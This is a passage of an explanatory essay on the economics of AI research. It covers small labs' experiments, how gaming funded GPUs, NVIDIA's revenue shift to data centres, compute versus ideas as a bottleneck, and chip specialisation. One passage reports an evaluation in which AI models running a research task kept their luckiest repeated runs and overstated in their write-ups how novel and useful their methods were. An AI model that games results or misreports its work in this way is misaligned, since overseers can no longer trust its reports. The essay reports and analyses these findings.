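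Small groups are in the best position when an idea does not need to be tested on a series of increasingly large models. FlashAttention gives the same results as ordinary attention, so its inventors did not have to show that a huge model would still learn well with it. Faster ways of splitting a model across many chips are harder for small groups to develop because testing them requires many chips. ZeRO, one such method, took almost no computation to develop, but its inventors tested it on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

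Small groups can also test changes that already help small models, as layer normalisation and rotary encoding did in experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, or run controlled studies of other people's successes. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, as an example. Researchers at first gave most of the credit to its training objective, and about three years passed before more careful experiments showed that they had exaggerated its role.

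Small experiments are most likely to hide ideas that perform worse than competing methods at every model size a small group can train. The only sign of such an idea's merit is that the gap narrows as the models grow, and by the standards of Lourie's team, measuring that reliably can take hundreds of runs at each size.

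## How did video games pay for AI's chips, and who pays now?

A university group can afford a few GPUs only because many other people buy similar chips. For most of the GPU's history, those buyers mainly wanted the chips for video games, and AI researchers benefited from a market they had not helped create. Most of the money now comes from AI companies and their suppliers, so the GPU's history may be a poor guide to how long researchers would have to wait for hardware that suits the next idea.

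### Why a mass market makes fast chips cheap

A company pays to design a chip once and then pays to manufacture each copy. If the design costs F, each copy costs c to make and the company sells N of them, the average cost per chip is

F/N + c

Hooker puts the cost of developing a modern chip at $30–80 million. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a design and $100 to make each chip. If it sells one chip to each of 2,000 laboratories, it has to charge $25,100 per chip to break even. If it sells one to each of 10 million gamers, it has to charge $105. The company also needs customers who keep buying, because it must pay for a new design every few years to stay ahead of ordinary processors.

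In the 1990s, makers of neural network chips sold to a small research field, so the fixed cost per chip (F/N) stayed high however good the design was. Makers of graphics cards had millions of customers. A game must calculate the colour of every pixel many times a second, and different parts of a GPU can draw different areas of the screen at once. Adding more parallel circuits improved the picture, which gave gamers a reason to replace cards that still worked.

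The Australian cluster of 2000 cost $150,913 and trained a neural network at 163 billion FLOP per second, or about $930 per billion FLOP per second. AlexNet's two gaming cards probably averaged about 950 billion. If the cards cost $1,000 and the rest of the computer $1,500, each billion FLOP per second cost about $2.60, some 350 times less than roughly a decade earlier. By Hooker's figures, ordinary processors were getting only about ten times faster per decade.

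Gamers paid the market price for graphics cards they wanted, and researchers bought the same cards at the same price, so calling this a subsidy is slightly misleading. "Subsidy" better describes NVIDIA's spending on features that few gamers used, above all CUDA, its system for general programming of GPUs.

### How much of it was an accident?

Economists call a cause exogenous if it comes from outside whatever they are studying. Here it means that demand for GPUs came from outside AI and would have grown just as fast if nobody had worked on neural networks. The timing of suitable chips was then an accident as far as AI was concerned. This matters for the pacing claim because it rules out the possibility that AI's success caused the chips to arrive.

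In 1999, NVIDIA introduced what it calls the first GPU. The chip was meant for computer games, and hardly anyone was thinking of using graphics chips for neural networks at the time.

CUDA fits this account less well. Understanding AI reports that by the mid-2000s Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, suspected that GPUs would be useful for more than games. He hoped scientists would use them for tasks such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and NVIDIA announced CUDA in 2006. Investors were dismayed. Ben Gilbert, who hosts a technology business podcast, said that NVIDIA was spending many billions on "an obscure corner of academic and scientific computing". By the end of 2008 NVIDIA's share price had fallen by 70%, although the financial crisis must explain part of that. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, and board members worried that the low share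 price would attract corporate raiders.

NVIDIA adapted its chips as well as its software for scientists. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2006 design replaced separate circuits for different stages of drawing with identical cores that could do a wider range of work. In 2008 NVIDIA added circuits for 64-bit numbers, whose extra precision is valuable in physical simulations but of little use in games.

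Part of the supply was therefore a deliberate and expensive bet, which NVIDIA could afford because people bought graphics cards. The bet was on science, so the reason for it still came from outside AI. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network that recognised speech. Hinton then wrote to NVIDIA that he had just told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one, but the company refused.

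CUDA's role does make the timing look more dependent on chance. Games alone would have produced cheap parallel chips, but the researchers who wrote neural networks as graphics programs in 2004 and 2005 got much smaller gains in training than those who later used CUDA. If NVIDIA's board had given up on CUDA in 2009, AI researchers might have waited several more years for another company to make GPUs easy to program.

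### NVIDIA's revenue since 2016

NVIDIA's accounts show when AI replaced games as its main source of revenue. Its financial years end in late January, so fiscal 2017 mostly covers 2016. The table's figures for the first two years come from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*. Those for 2019 to 2023 come from Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Revenues*, which draws on the annual filings, and those for the last three years come from NVIDIA's *Segment Information*.

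| Fiscal year | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue | Data centres' share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion | 7% |
| 2017 | $4.1 billion | $0.8 billion | 12% |
| 2019 | $6.2 billion | $2.9 billion | 25% |
| 2021 | $7.8 billion | $6.7 billion | 40% |
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | $10.6 billion | 39% |
| 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion | 56% |
| 2024 | $10.4 billion | $47.5 billion | 78% |
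| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $115.2 billion | 88% |
| 2026 | $16.0 billion | $193.7 billion | 90% |

Almost ten years after NVIDIA announced CUDA, its data-centre business brought in only $339 million a year. Data centres overtook gaming in fiscal 2023. Gaming revenue fell by 27% that year in what Huang called a "post-pandemic downturn" (NVIDIA, 2023), but data-centre revenue was higher than even gaming's record from the year before. ChatGPT came out only two months before that fiscal year ended, so most of the change came before the chatbot boom.

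These categories only roughly match the uses of the chips. NVIDIA would have counted AlexNet's two cards as gaming sales, and it probably counted some other early AI revenue that way too. Data-centre revenue also includes scientific computing and, in fiscal 2026, $31.4 billion of networking equipment. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall picture.

In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion (93%) from data centres. Data-centre revenue in that quarter alone was more than the $79 billion that gaming brought in over the eight fiscal years from 2019 to 2026. It was also more than the $76.7 billion that NVIDIA had spent on research and development in its entire history up to January 2026, according to *Business*, part of the company's annual filing.

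NVIDIA no longer publishes a figure for gaming. Andreadis (2026), in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming*, pointed out that the company's August results left out its gaming brand. According to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment*, a category called Edge Computing has combined gaming with workstations, cars and other products since the quarter that ended in April 2026. The whole category's revenue was $8.2 billion in the October quarter.

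Sales of gaming cards could not pay for today's pace of chip development. NVIDIA's operating expenses, which include research but not manufacturing, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, a rate of about $37 billion a year. Its graphics segment, which combines gaming and workstation cards, had sales of $22.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Games now also benefit from the development of AI chips. Gaming cards contain the tensor cores that NVIDIA introduced for AI, and use them to run a neural network that raises a game's frame rate.

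### Chips designed for AI

NVIDIA started adding features for neural networks well before AI was its largest market, just as it had built CUDA before the market for it had grown large. Del Sozzo and colleagues date hardware support for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, to 2016, and the first tensor cores to 2017. In fiscal 2017, NVIDIA's gaming revenue was still almost five times its data-centre revenue.

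Later features followed AI research closely. In 2020, NVIDIA added circuits that skip regular patterns of zeros. Its H100, from the 2022 generation of chips, has what the company calls a Transformer Engine, which speeds up transformers by using 8-bit numbers where it can. NVIDIA added support for 4-bit numbers in 2024.

Tensor cores came five years after AlexNet, and the Transformer Engine came five years after the transformer. About 17 years passed between the convolutional network of 1989 and the first GPU version in 2006, which ran on a chip made for graphics.

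Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how quickly NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs improved from the mid-2000s to 2025. The last column of the table converts their doubling times into growth over ten years.

| Measure | Doubling time in years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 1.43 | about 127-fold |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 1.67 | about 63-fold |
| Speed with 64-bit numbers | 2.05 to 3.79 | 6- to 29-fold |
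| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | about 8-fold |
| Price at release | 5.03 | about 4-fold |
| Power consumption | about 15 | about 1.6-fold |

Neural networks can use 16-bit numbers for most of their work, while many scientific simulations need 64-bit ones. The scientists NVIDIA created CUDA for have therefore seen the slowest gains in speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that 64-bit circuits became a lower priority.

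Prices rose too, but far less than speed. If speed grows 127-fold while price grows fourfold, the amount of 16-bit calculation per dollar grows about 32-fold in ten years, or doubles every two years. Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than speed, so to keep the chip busy, a program now needs to do about 16 times as many calculations per byte moved to or from memory as it did ten years earlier. This favours large matrix multiplications even more than before.

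Some of this growth came from changes that NVIDIA can make only once, such as adding tensor cores or moving to smaller number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that Huang's law, a popular measure, gives almost double the rate of progress they found because it compares speeds at different levels of precision. Chip designers cannot keep shortening the numbers, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

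### Customers who build their own

The largest buyers of AI chips also design some themselves, including two recent chips that have no connection to games. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, came out in November 2025, and Amazon's Trainium3 began shipping the next month (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

These companies can do this because they use enough chips themselves to justify the cost of designing them. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that the five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025, an average of more than $80 billion each. Even if a leading chip now costs $800 million to design, ten times Hooker's upper figure, that is about 1% of this average. A chip that did the same work 5% more cheaply could soon repay the cost of its design.

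Startups such as d-Matrix and Etched are designing chips specifically for transformers. In the 1990s, companies with chips for neural networks in general had trouble finding customers, but investors will now fund a chip for a single type of neural network.

GPUs still bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue, according to Patel and Singh, and forecasts put NVIDIA's share of the market at 70–75% through the decade. Revenue probably understates the role of in-house chips, because Google doesn't sell the TPUs it makes for its own use. Revenue also includes NVIDIA's profit. With a gross margin of about 75%, the company charges roughly four times what a product costs to make.

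### Memory and the supply of gaming cards

More spending cannot immediately increase the supply of every component. Patel and Singh report that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, became scarce in 2025 and will probably remain so until at least the end of 2027.

Language models need so much memory partly because of the way they generate text. A transformer stores the keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. For Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, this takes about half a megabyte per token. A text of 128,000 tokens, which is longer than the model was built to handle, would need 69 gigabytes, while the model's weights take up only 13. Llama 3 8B shares each set of keys and values among four sets of queries, which cuts the requirement to 17 gigabytes. Researchers are still adapting their ideas to chips, even as chips are adapted to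 AI. Patel and Singh see hardware as the driver of a series of such changes to attention, each of which reduces memory traffic.

NVIDIA has used high-bandwidth memory in data-centre GPUs since 2016, while its gaming cards use a cheaper kind. Its sales figures do not clearly show that the memory shortage has hurt gamers, even though the same few manufacturers make both kinds. Gaming revenue rose 41% in fiscal 2026. It fell 13% to $3.7 billion in the last quarter of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report*, but Blackwood, in *Nvidia results for fourth-quarter and Fiscal 2026*, attributes the fall to inventories returning to normal.

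It has been harder to tell since then. Edge Computing revenue in the October 2026 quarter was 42% higher than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. However, that category includes the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, and Blackwood reports that demand for it had already caused workstation revenue to surge. Revenue can also rise while Nvidia sells fewer cards, if each card costs more.

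### From waiting to feedback

Before 2012, nobody would pay for large numbers of chips suited to neural networks until the networks produced impressive results, and it was hard to produce those results without the chips. The obstacle was as much economic as technical, since a government or a rich company could have paid for neural network chips in the 1990s and kept improving them. Gamers removed this obstacle by paying for suitable chips to play video games.

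The supply of GPUs before 2012 is some of the best evidence for the pacing claim, because it did not depend on AI's success. The years since then provide weaker evidence. Compute and performance have both risen enormously, but good results now bring in money for more compute, so we can't tell from the rise in both which caused the other. This change was gradual. It had begun by 2016, when NVIDIA added 16-bit circuits for AI, and was well under way by fiscal 2023.

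Investors' expectations are part of this feedback. Investors had punished NVIDIA for building chips ahead of demand, but by 2025 they were rewarding it for doing so. Understanding AI puts the company's market value in 2012 at less than $10 billion. In July 2025, the shares held by outsiders alone were worth about $4.0 trillion, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2026).

If a new idea showed commercial promise today, its supporters would not have to wait for an unrelated industry to produce a suitable chip, because AI companies could pay for one. The two examples above suggest a delay of about five years between an important idea and chip features designed for it, and less if somebody rushes. But AlexNet and the transformer had both already succeeded on existing GPUs. Companies respond to ideas that have shown results, and an idea that runs badly on current chips might be unable to produce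 the results it needs to attract funding for a better one, as happened with neural networks in the 1990s.

### If AI spending fell

The supply of chips now depends on a much narrower group of customers than it did when gamers paid. Chen (2026) showed in *Chart* that the hyperscalers, a few very large cloud and internet companies, accounted for $48.7 billion of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and all other customers for $40.3 billion. In the October quarter the figures were $60.1 billion and $47.5 billion. Revenue from the other customers had almost tripled in a year, according to secwatch.observer, but they include specialised AI clouds that rent out GPUs, so much of their demand also depends on the AI boom.

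Two direct customers together accounted for 36% of NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2026. They may not be the final users, because NVIDIA's direct customers include manufacturers and distributors that sell to others.

NVIDIA has also increased its commitments to its own suppliers, from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At its October gross margin of 74.8%, the products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at that rate. NVIDIA evidently expects to sell much more. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports total commitments of $540 billion to suppliers and customers, and says rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing.

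In fiscal 2023 NVIDIA had two large markets, gaming and data centres. Gaming revenue fell by 27% that year, but growth in data-centre sales kept total revenue flat, and research spending still rose by 39%, to $7.3 billion. No other part of the business could now make up for a comparable fall in data-centre revenue.

A fall in spending would not necessarily be a disaster for research. If NVIDIA's data-centre revenue had been half as large in the October quarter, its total revenue would still have been about $62 billion, more than the $57 billion of a year earlier. Existing chips would keep working, and their owners might rent them out cheaply, which would help small groups with unusual ideas. Research would suffer later if NVIDIA and its suppliers postponed new designs and factories. Researchers whose ideas needed a new kind of chip would then have trouble finding anyone to pay for it, unless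 the chip also had buyers in another market.

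## Is AI research now short of computing power or of ideas?

AI companies' heavy spending on chips doesn't show whether their researchers are short of compute or of ideas. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of that is for serving customers. OpenAI may be spending the rest because it has many good ideas to test, or because it has found nothing better to do than train bigger models.

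Whether research is short of computing power or of ideas matters for premise 4 of the pacing argument, that compute is now abundant. If researchers have enough compute to test any good idea, the premise looks sound, and they are short of ideas. If they lack the chips to test their ideas, someone may already have written down the one the field needs.

### More machines, more ideas

People who think ideas follow computing power note that many of the ideas are old. MIT FutureTech points out that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the pieces before it. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957, and was discussing deep networks by 1962. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed using a neural network for Shannon's task. On this view, faster machines would have brought the remaining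 ideas sooner, partly because researchers would have had more reason to look for algorithms that make good use of computing power.

MIT FutureTech applies the same reasoning to the future and describes three possibilities. Companies could soon build AI powerful enough to transform the economy if it needs only a few more tenfold increases in spending. If it needs more, spending will have to slow to match revenue, because on current trends training a leading model would cost more than world GDP by 2040. In the worst case, everyone would have to wait decades for better hardware.

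None of these scenarios allows for better algorithms to shorten the wait, which is a surprising omission. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods halved the compute needed every eight months, a fall of about 65% a year. MIT FutureTech's own figures imply that the cost of a calculation has fallen by about 29% a year since 2012. Even if the estimate by Ho and colleagues is much too high, better methods have probably done as much as cheaper hardware to shorten the wait.

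The pseudonymous essayist Gwern described a more radical position, the scaling hypothesis, which holds that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. If that is right, AGI needs no further deep idea, only more compute and data.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet and GPT-3 and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling as a low-risk investment, he said, because more compute and data in a known recipe reliably gave a better model, while research might find nothing. As a result, everyone did the same thing, and the field ended up with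 "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

Sutskever agrees with MIT FutureTech about the past. He said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough computing power for tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thinks computers are now big enough to show whether most ideas work. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, and he recalled that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. His conversion is about right, but Google's team used only eight.

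Patel objected that people came to trust the transformer gradually, as it kept working in larger and larger models. He argued that a company with 50 ideas and modest compute might not be able to tell which one was the next transformer. He added that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised. Sutskever replied that the larger companies spread their compute over many projects and products, and that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others if its approach was correct.

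Sutskever's answer works for some ideas and not for others. He thinks the main weakness of current models is that they generalise much worse than people, and he gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. A method that learned that efficiently would stand out in a small test, without a series of larger and larger models. But if an idea starts out worse than the standard method and overtakes it only at large scale, his company, SSI, could easily miss it. He also has an obvious interest in believing that a few billion dollars is enough.

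Sutskever himself raised a more serious doubt, which is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. People prove that efficient learning is possible, but if their neurons do compute that much, the missing principle behind such learning might need far more compute than SSI has, and finding it would be harder. He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

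### Hooker on the end of scaling

Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that small models now routinely beat much larger ones, as Llama 3 8B does Falcon 180B. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public ranking of open models. She credits techniques that add little to training compute, including training on people's preferences, letting a model write out its reasoning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

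Comparing the models' sizes exaggerates the saving in compute. Falcon has more than 20 times as many weights as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six FLOP per weight per token, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The result still supports Hooker, since Llama is the better model and took a fifth of the compute. Distillation is weaker evidence, because someone must first train the larger model. Training models to reason also now takes a lot of compute. Sutskever said that, by some accounts, companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for the initial training.

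Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text, not how well it does useful tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) support her in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a review of existing data which found that performance on tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. But this finding also supports the view that research is short of computing power, because if researchers cannot extrapolate from small models to useful abilities, they need larger experiments to find out which ideas work.

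Her complaint about culture is harder to measure. She says the belief in scaling has marginalised universities and led company laboratories to stop publishing. Sutskever, for example, told Patel that he had opinions about why people learn so well but could not discuss them. When one company keeps an idea secret, the rest of the field lacks it even though it exists, and several companies may each pay to test it.

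### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists would ask how easily a company can replace experimental compute with researchers' thinking. With careful design, a researcher may learn from one run what would otherwise take ten. But thinking can't replace every experiment, because at some point researchers have to test an idea to find out whether it works.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that wants to do the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the research.

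Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, γ is the weight on compute, and F is effective research effort. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Take γ = ½ and start with one unit of each input, so that F = 1. The company then hires ten times as many researchers but buys no more chips. If σ = 2, the exponent inside the brackets is ½, and

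F = (½ × 1 + ½ × √10)² ≈ 4.3

If σ = ½, that exponent is −1, and

F = 1/(½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With ten times as many researchers, the difference between an elasticity of ½ and one of 2 is noticeable but not huge. With 1,000 times as many, the result depends almost entirely on the elasticity. If it is ½, adding researchers can never more than double the research effort.

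The speed of progress may rise by less than a factor of F, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising F to a power λ of at most 1. If λ is ½, the 4.3-fold gain shrinks to 2.1-fold. When Patel asked Sutskever what a company would gain from running a million copies of Sutskever, he predicted diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently from one another.

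### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are strong substitutes and that a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per researcher.

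They then tried another version of the formula, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models rather than raw compute. They calculated the number of such experiments by dividing research compute by the compute needed to train a leading model, then multiplying by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

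Prices explain the contradiction. Suppose the price of a calculation falls tenfold while leading models grow to need 1,000 times as many calculations. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much as before. A company that shifts its spending from wages to compute is buying more of something that got cheaper if we count calculations, but paying more and more for something it apparently cannot do without if we count full-size experiments.

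The data behind the second result have a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used to train that company's models. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. Because that input never changes, the calculation provides very little evidence about how companies trade it against the other input. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

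The substitutes result is also less solid than it looks. Whitfill and Wu write that they got qualitatively similar results in every check, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side. This would make little difference to the company in the example above, whose research effort would still nearly triple if it hired ten times as many researchers. But the headline figure depends heavily on how one prices compute, and neither estimate should change anyone's view much.

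### Where the compute goes

The assumed ratio of one to three came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which gave $1 billion for research compute and $3 billion for compute to train models. Epoch AI says it is not entirely clear what these categories mean. The $3 billion may well include a lot of experiments.

Epoch AI's own estimate puts final training runs at about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development that year. That leaves about nine dollars of other research and development for every dollar of final training, instead of 33 cents. Epoch AI started with reports of OpenAI's total spending and estimated the cost of the final run for each model released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It did not count the trial runs that prepared for these as final. Epoch AI says that other AI companies also spend most of their research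 compute on experiments.

If the ratio stayed constant, correcting it would not change Whitfill and Wu's elasticities, because it would cancel out when comparing years. The correction would matter if the ratio changed, for example because companies ran few experiments in 2016 and many in 2024. Nobody has published the figures needed to check whether it did.

Heavy spending on experiments fits both views. A company will use all its chips if it has more good ideas than it can test, or if it cannot tell good ideas from bad ones and has to try them all. Sutskever's SSI is a bet that better judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed, which means betting that σ is high.

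The question is harder to answer when AI models do some of the research, because coming up with ideas then uses chips too. If the models become good researchers, companies could respond to a shortage of ideas by buying more chips. Companies also have to divide their compute between running AI researchers and running those researchers' experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute for running the researchers and leaves the division for future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the two uses as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data and the compute for training.

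### Asking AI models for a new training method

Epoch AI has tested how good AI models are at this kind of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. People had recently published a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, but neither of the two had seen it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to four GPUs for a month, and no internet access.

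GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training. Comparing scores after similar amounts of time, and excluding gains from outside the task's rules, lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, kept the luckiest results, and overstated in their write-ups how new and useful their methods were.

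Those repeated runs are weak evidence that the models were short of ideas rather than computing power. A researcher with many promising ideas and too few GPUs would be unlikely to spend GPU time repeating a run. But the models may have been trying to get a higher score, and Owen and Bye did not report what happened with ten times as many GPU-hours.

Newer models that already seemed to know about SDPO did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up on it. This is a new form of the false negative seen in small experiments, since the tests counted against an idea known to work. Another model had the text of the paper and also fell short. So besides ideas and compute, these models needed the skill to make a good idea work, and they lacked it.

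Sutskever described the human version of this skill to Patel. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the program has a bug, and a researcher who always trusts the data will abandon correct ideas. He decides when to keep debugging by relying on a strong prior belief about how things should work. A researcher with this judgement would need fewer experiments, although one who stubbornly pursued a bad idea would waste many.

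Other tests have had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

AI models do much better when each attempt is quick to score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked models to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting program took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap, but none of the models found a fundamentally new method. Anthropic also chose small models for its experiments with automated researchers, so that each training run would take less than two hours.

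The companies describe a similar limit. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, while people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. A missing idea for AGI would presumably be one of those major shifts. These results may soon be out of date, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find fast progress on abilities that matter for AI research.

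### Why mathematics went differently

In the same autumn, AI produced some of the most important mathematical results in decades. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

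AI models that can have ideas about prime numbers can probably have ideas about neural networks too. The main difference is how hard the ideas are to check. The proof checker Lean can determine exactly whether a step in a proof is valid, without anyone training a model. To judge a training method, researchers have to train models with it, usually several times, and the result depends on the settings, chance and the size of the model.

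Mathematical progress also accumulates more safely, because a model that has proved an intermediate result can rely on it for the rest of the proof. An improvement to a training method, however, may disappear in a bigger model or overlap with another improvement, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they reversed four changes to the transformer together. Because computers can check proofs, developers can also give their models an enormous amount of practice at writing them.

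An idea that is quick to check can still be hard to find. In July 2026 a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample can be verified extremely quickly, but brute force would be very unlikely to find it. The model had to search well, and when each candidate can be checked quickly and with certainty, a search can continue for as long as somebody pays for the chips.

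The contrast is partly unfair to AI research, though. The famous proofs are the successes among many attempts, some by unreleased models, and Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Owen and Bye, by contrast, tested public models on one training problem. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, warns that successes also get most of the attention in reports of AI's contributions to AI research.

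Mathematics is still good evidence that more computing power can produce new ideas when those ideas are easy to check. This supports MIT FutureTech's side of the argument, though in a different way, because here computers generate the ideas themselves. If models produced many more ideas in AI research, the shortage would shift to experiments, unless the models also learned to judge ideas from small tests.

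### How to tell the two shortages apart

Faster progress in AI would not show whether research is short of computing power or of ideas, because human research, training compute and AI's own research have all been rising together. METR points out that crediting progress to AI's own research requires first separating out the other two, and that the progress becomes visible only after a new model exists.

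A better test would change one input while holding the other fixed. A company could randomly choose ideas its researchers dropped after small experiments and train models based on them at full size. If many of these models beat the standard method, the company had good ideas but lacked the compute to recognise them. If almost none did, more compute for testing would have helped very little. Magnusson and colleagues did this for collections of training text, but nobody has published such a test for really new designs.

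AI agents make another experiment possible, because researchers can copy them exactly. They could run Epoch AI's task with one agent and 3,000 GPU-hours, with one agent and 30,000 GPU-hours, and with ten agents that plan together and share 3,000 GPU-hours. A big improvement from the extra GPU-hours alone would point to a shortage of compute. If the extra agents helped and the extra GPU-hours did not, ideas would be the scarcer input. A further group of agents should get the SDPO paper at the start. If they still fell far short with 30,000 GPU-hours, the main obstacle would be carrying out an idea, rather than a lack of compute or ideas.

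## Could chips built for today's models slow a different idea?

A laboratory can have plenty of compute and still be unable to test an idea if its chips run that idea badly. Premise 4 of the pacing argument is that today's compute is both abundant and flexible enough for the next idea. Hooker doubts that it is flexible enough, because she expects specialised chips to make other ideas more expensive to try.

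"The Hardware Lottery" (2020) bases its argument on the time and money needed to make a chip, which it put at two to three years and $30–80 million. It also noted that a chip makes economic sense only if its main use lasts more than three years. A designer who starts today therefore has to guess what customers will run five or six years from now. Matrix multiplication is the safe guess, so chips get better at it, and researchers have another reason to choose ideas that use it.

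The most advanced chips now cost much more than this to develop. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing a chip, including its software, costs about $540 million for the 5-nanometre generation and $725 million for the 2-nanometre generation. An experimental chip can use older, cheaper manufacturing, but then it has to compete with GPUs that use the newest.

### Capsule networks on accelerators

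The best-documented case is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and others designed to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with objects seen from a new angle. *Matrix capsules with EM routing* (Hinton et al., 2018) describes a capsule as a group of units that represent different properties of one thing. A capsule for a nose, for example, has one number for whether a nose is present and a 4-by-4 matrix for its position relative to the viewer.

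Capsules vote on what larger object they belong to. The nose capsule multiplies its matrix by a learned matrix that relates noses to faces to predict where the face is. If the mouth capsule predicts a face in the same place, there probably is one. In a step called routing, the network then adjusts the weight of each vote over several rounds so that votes that agree count for more.

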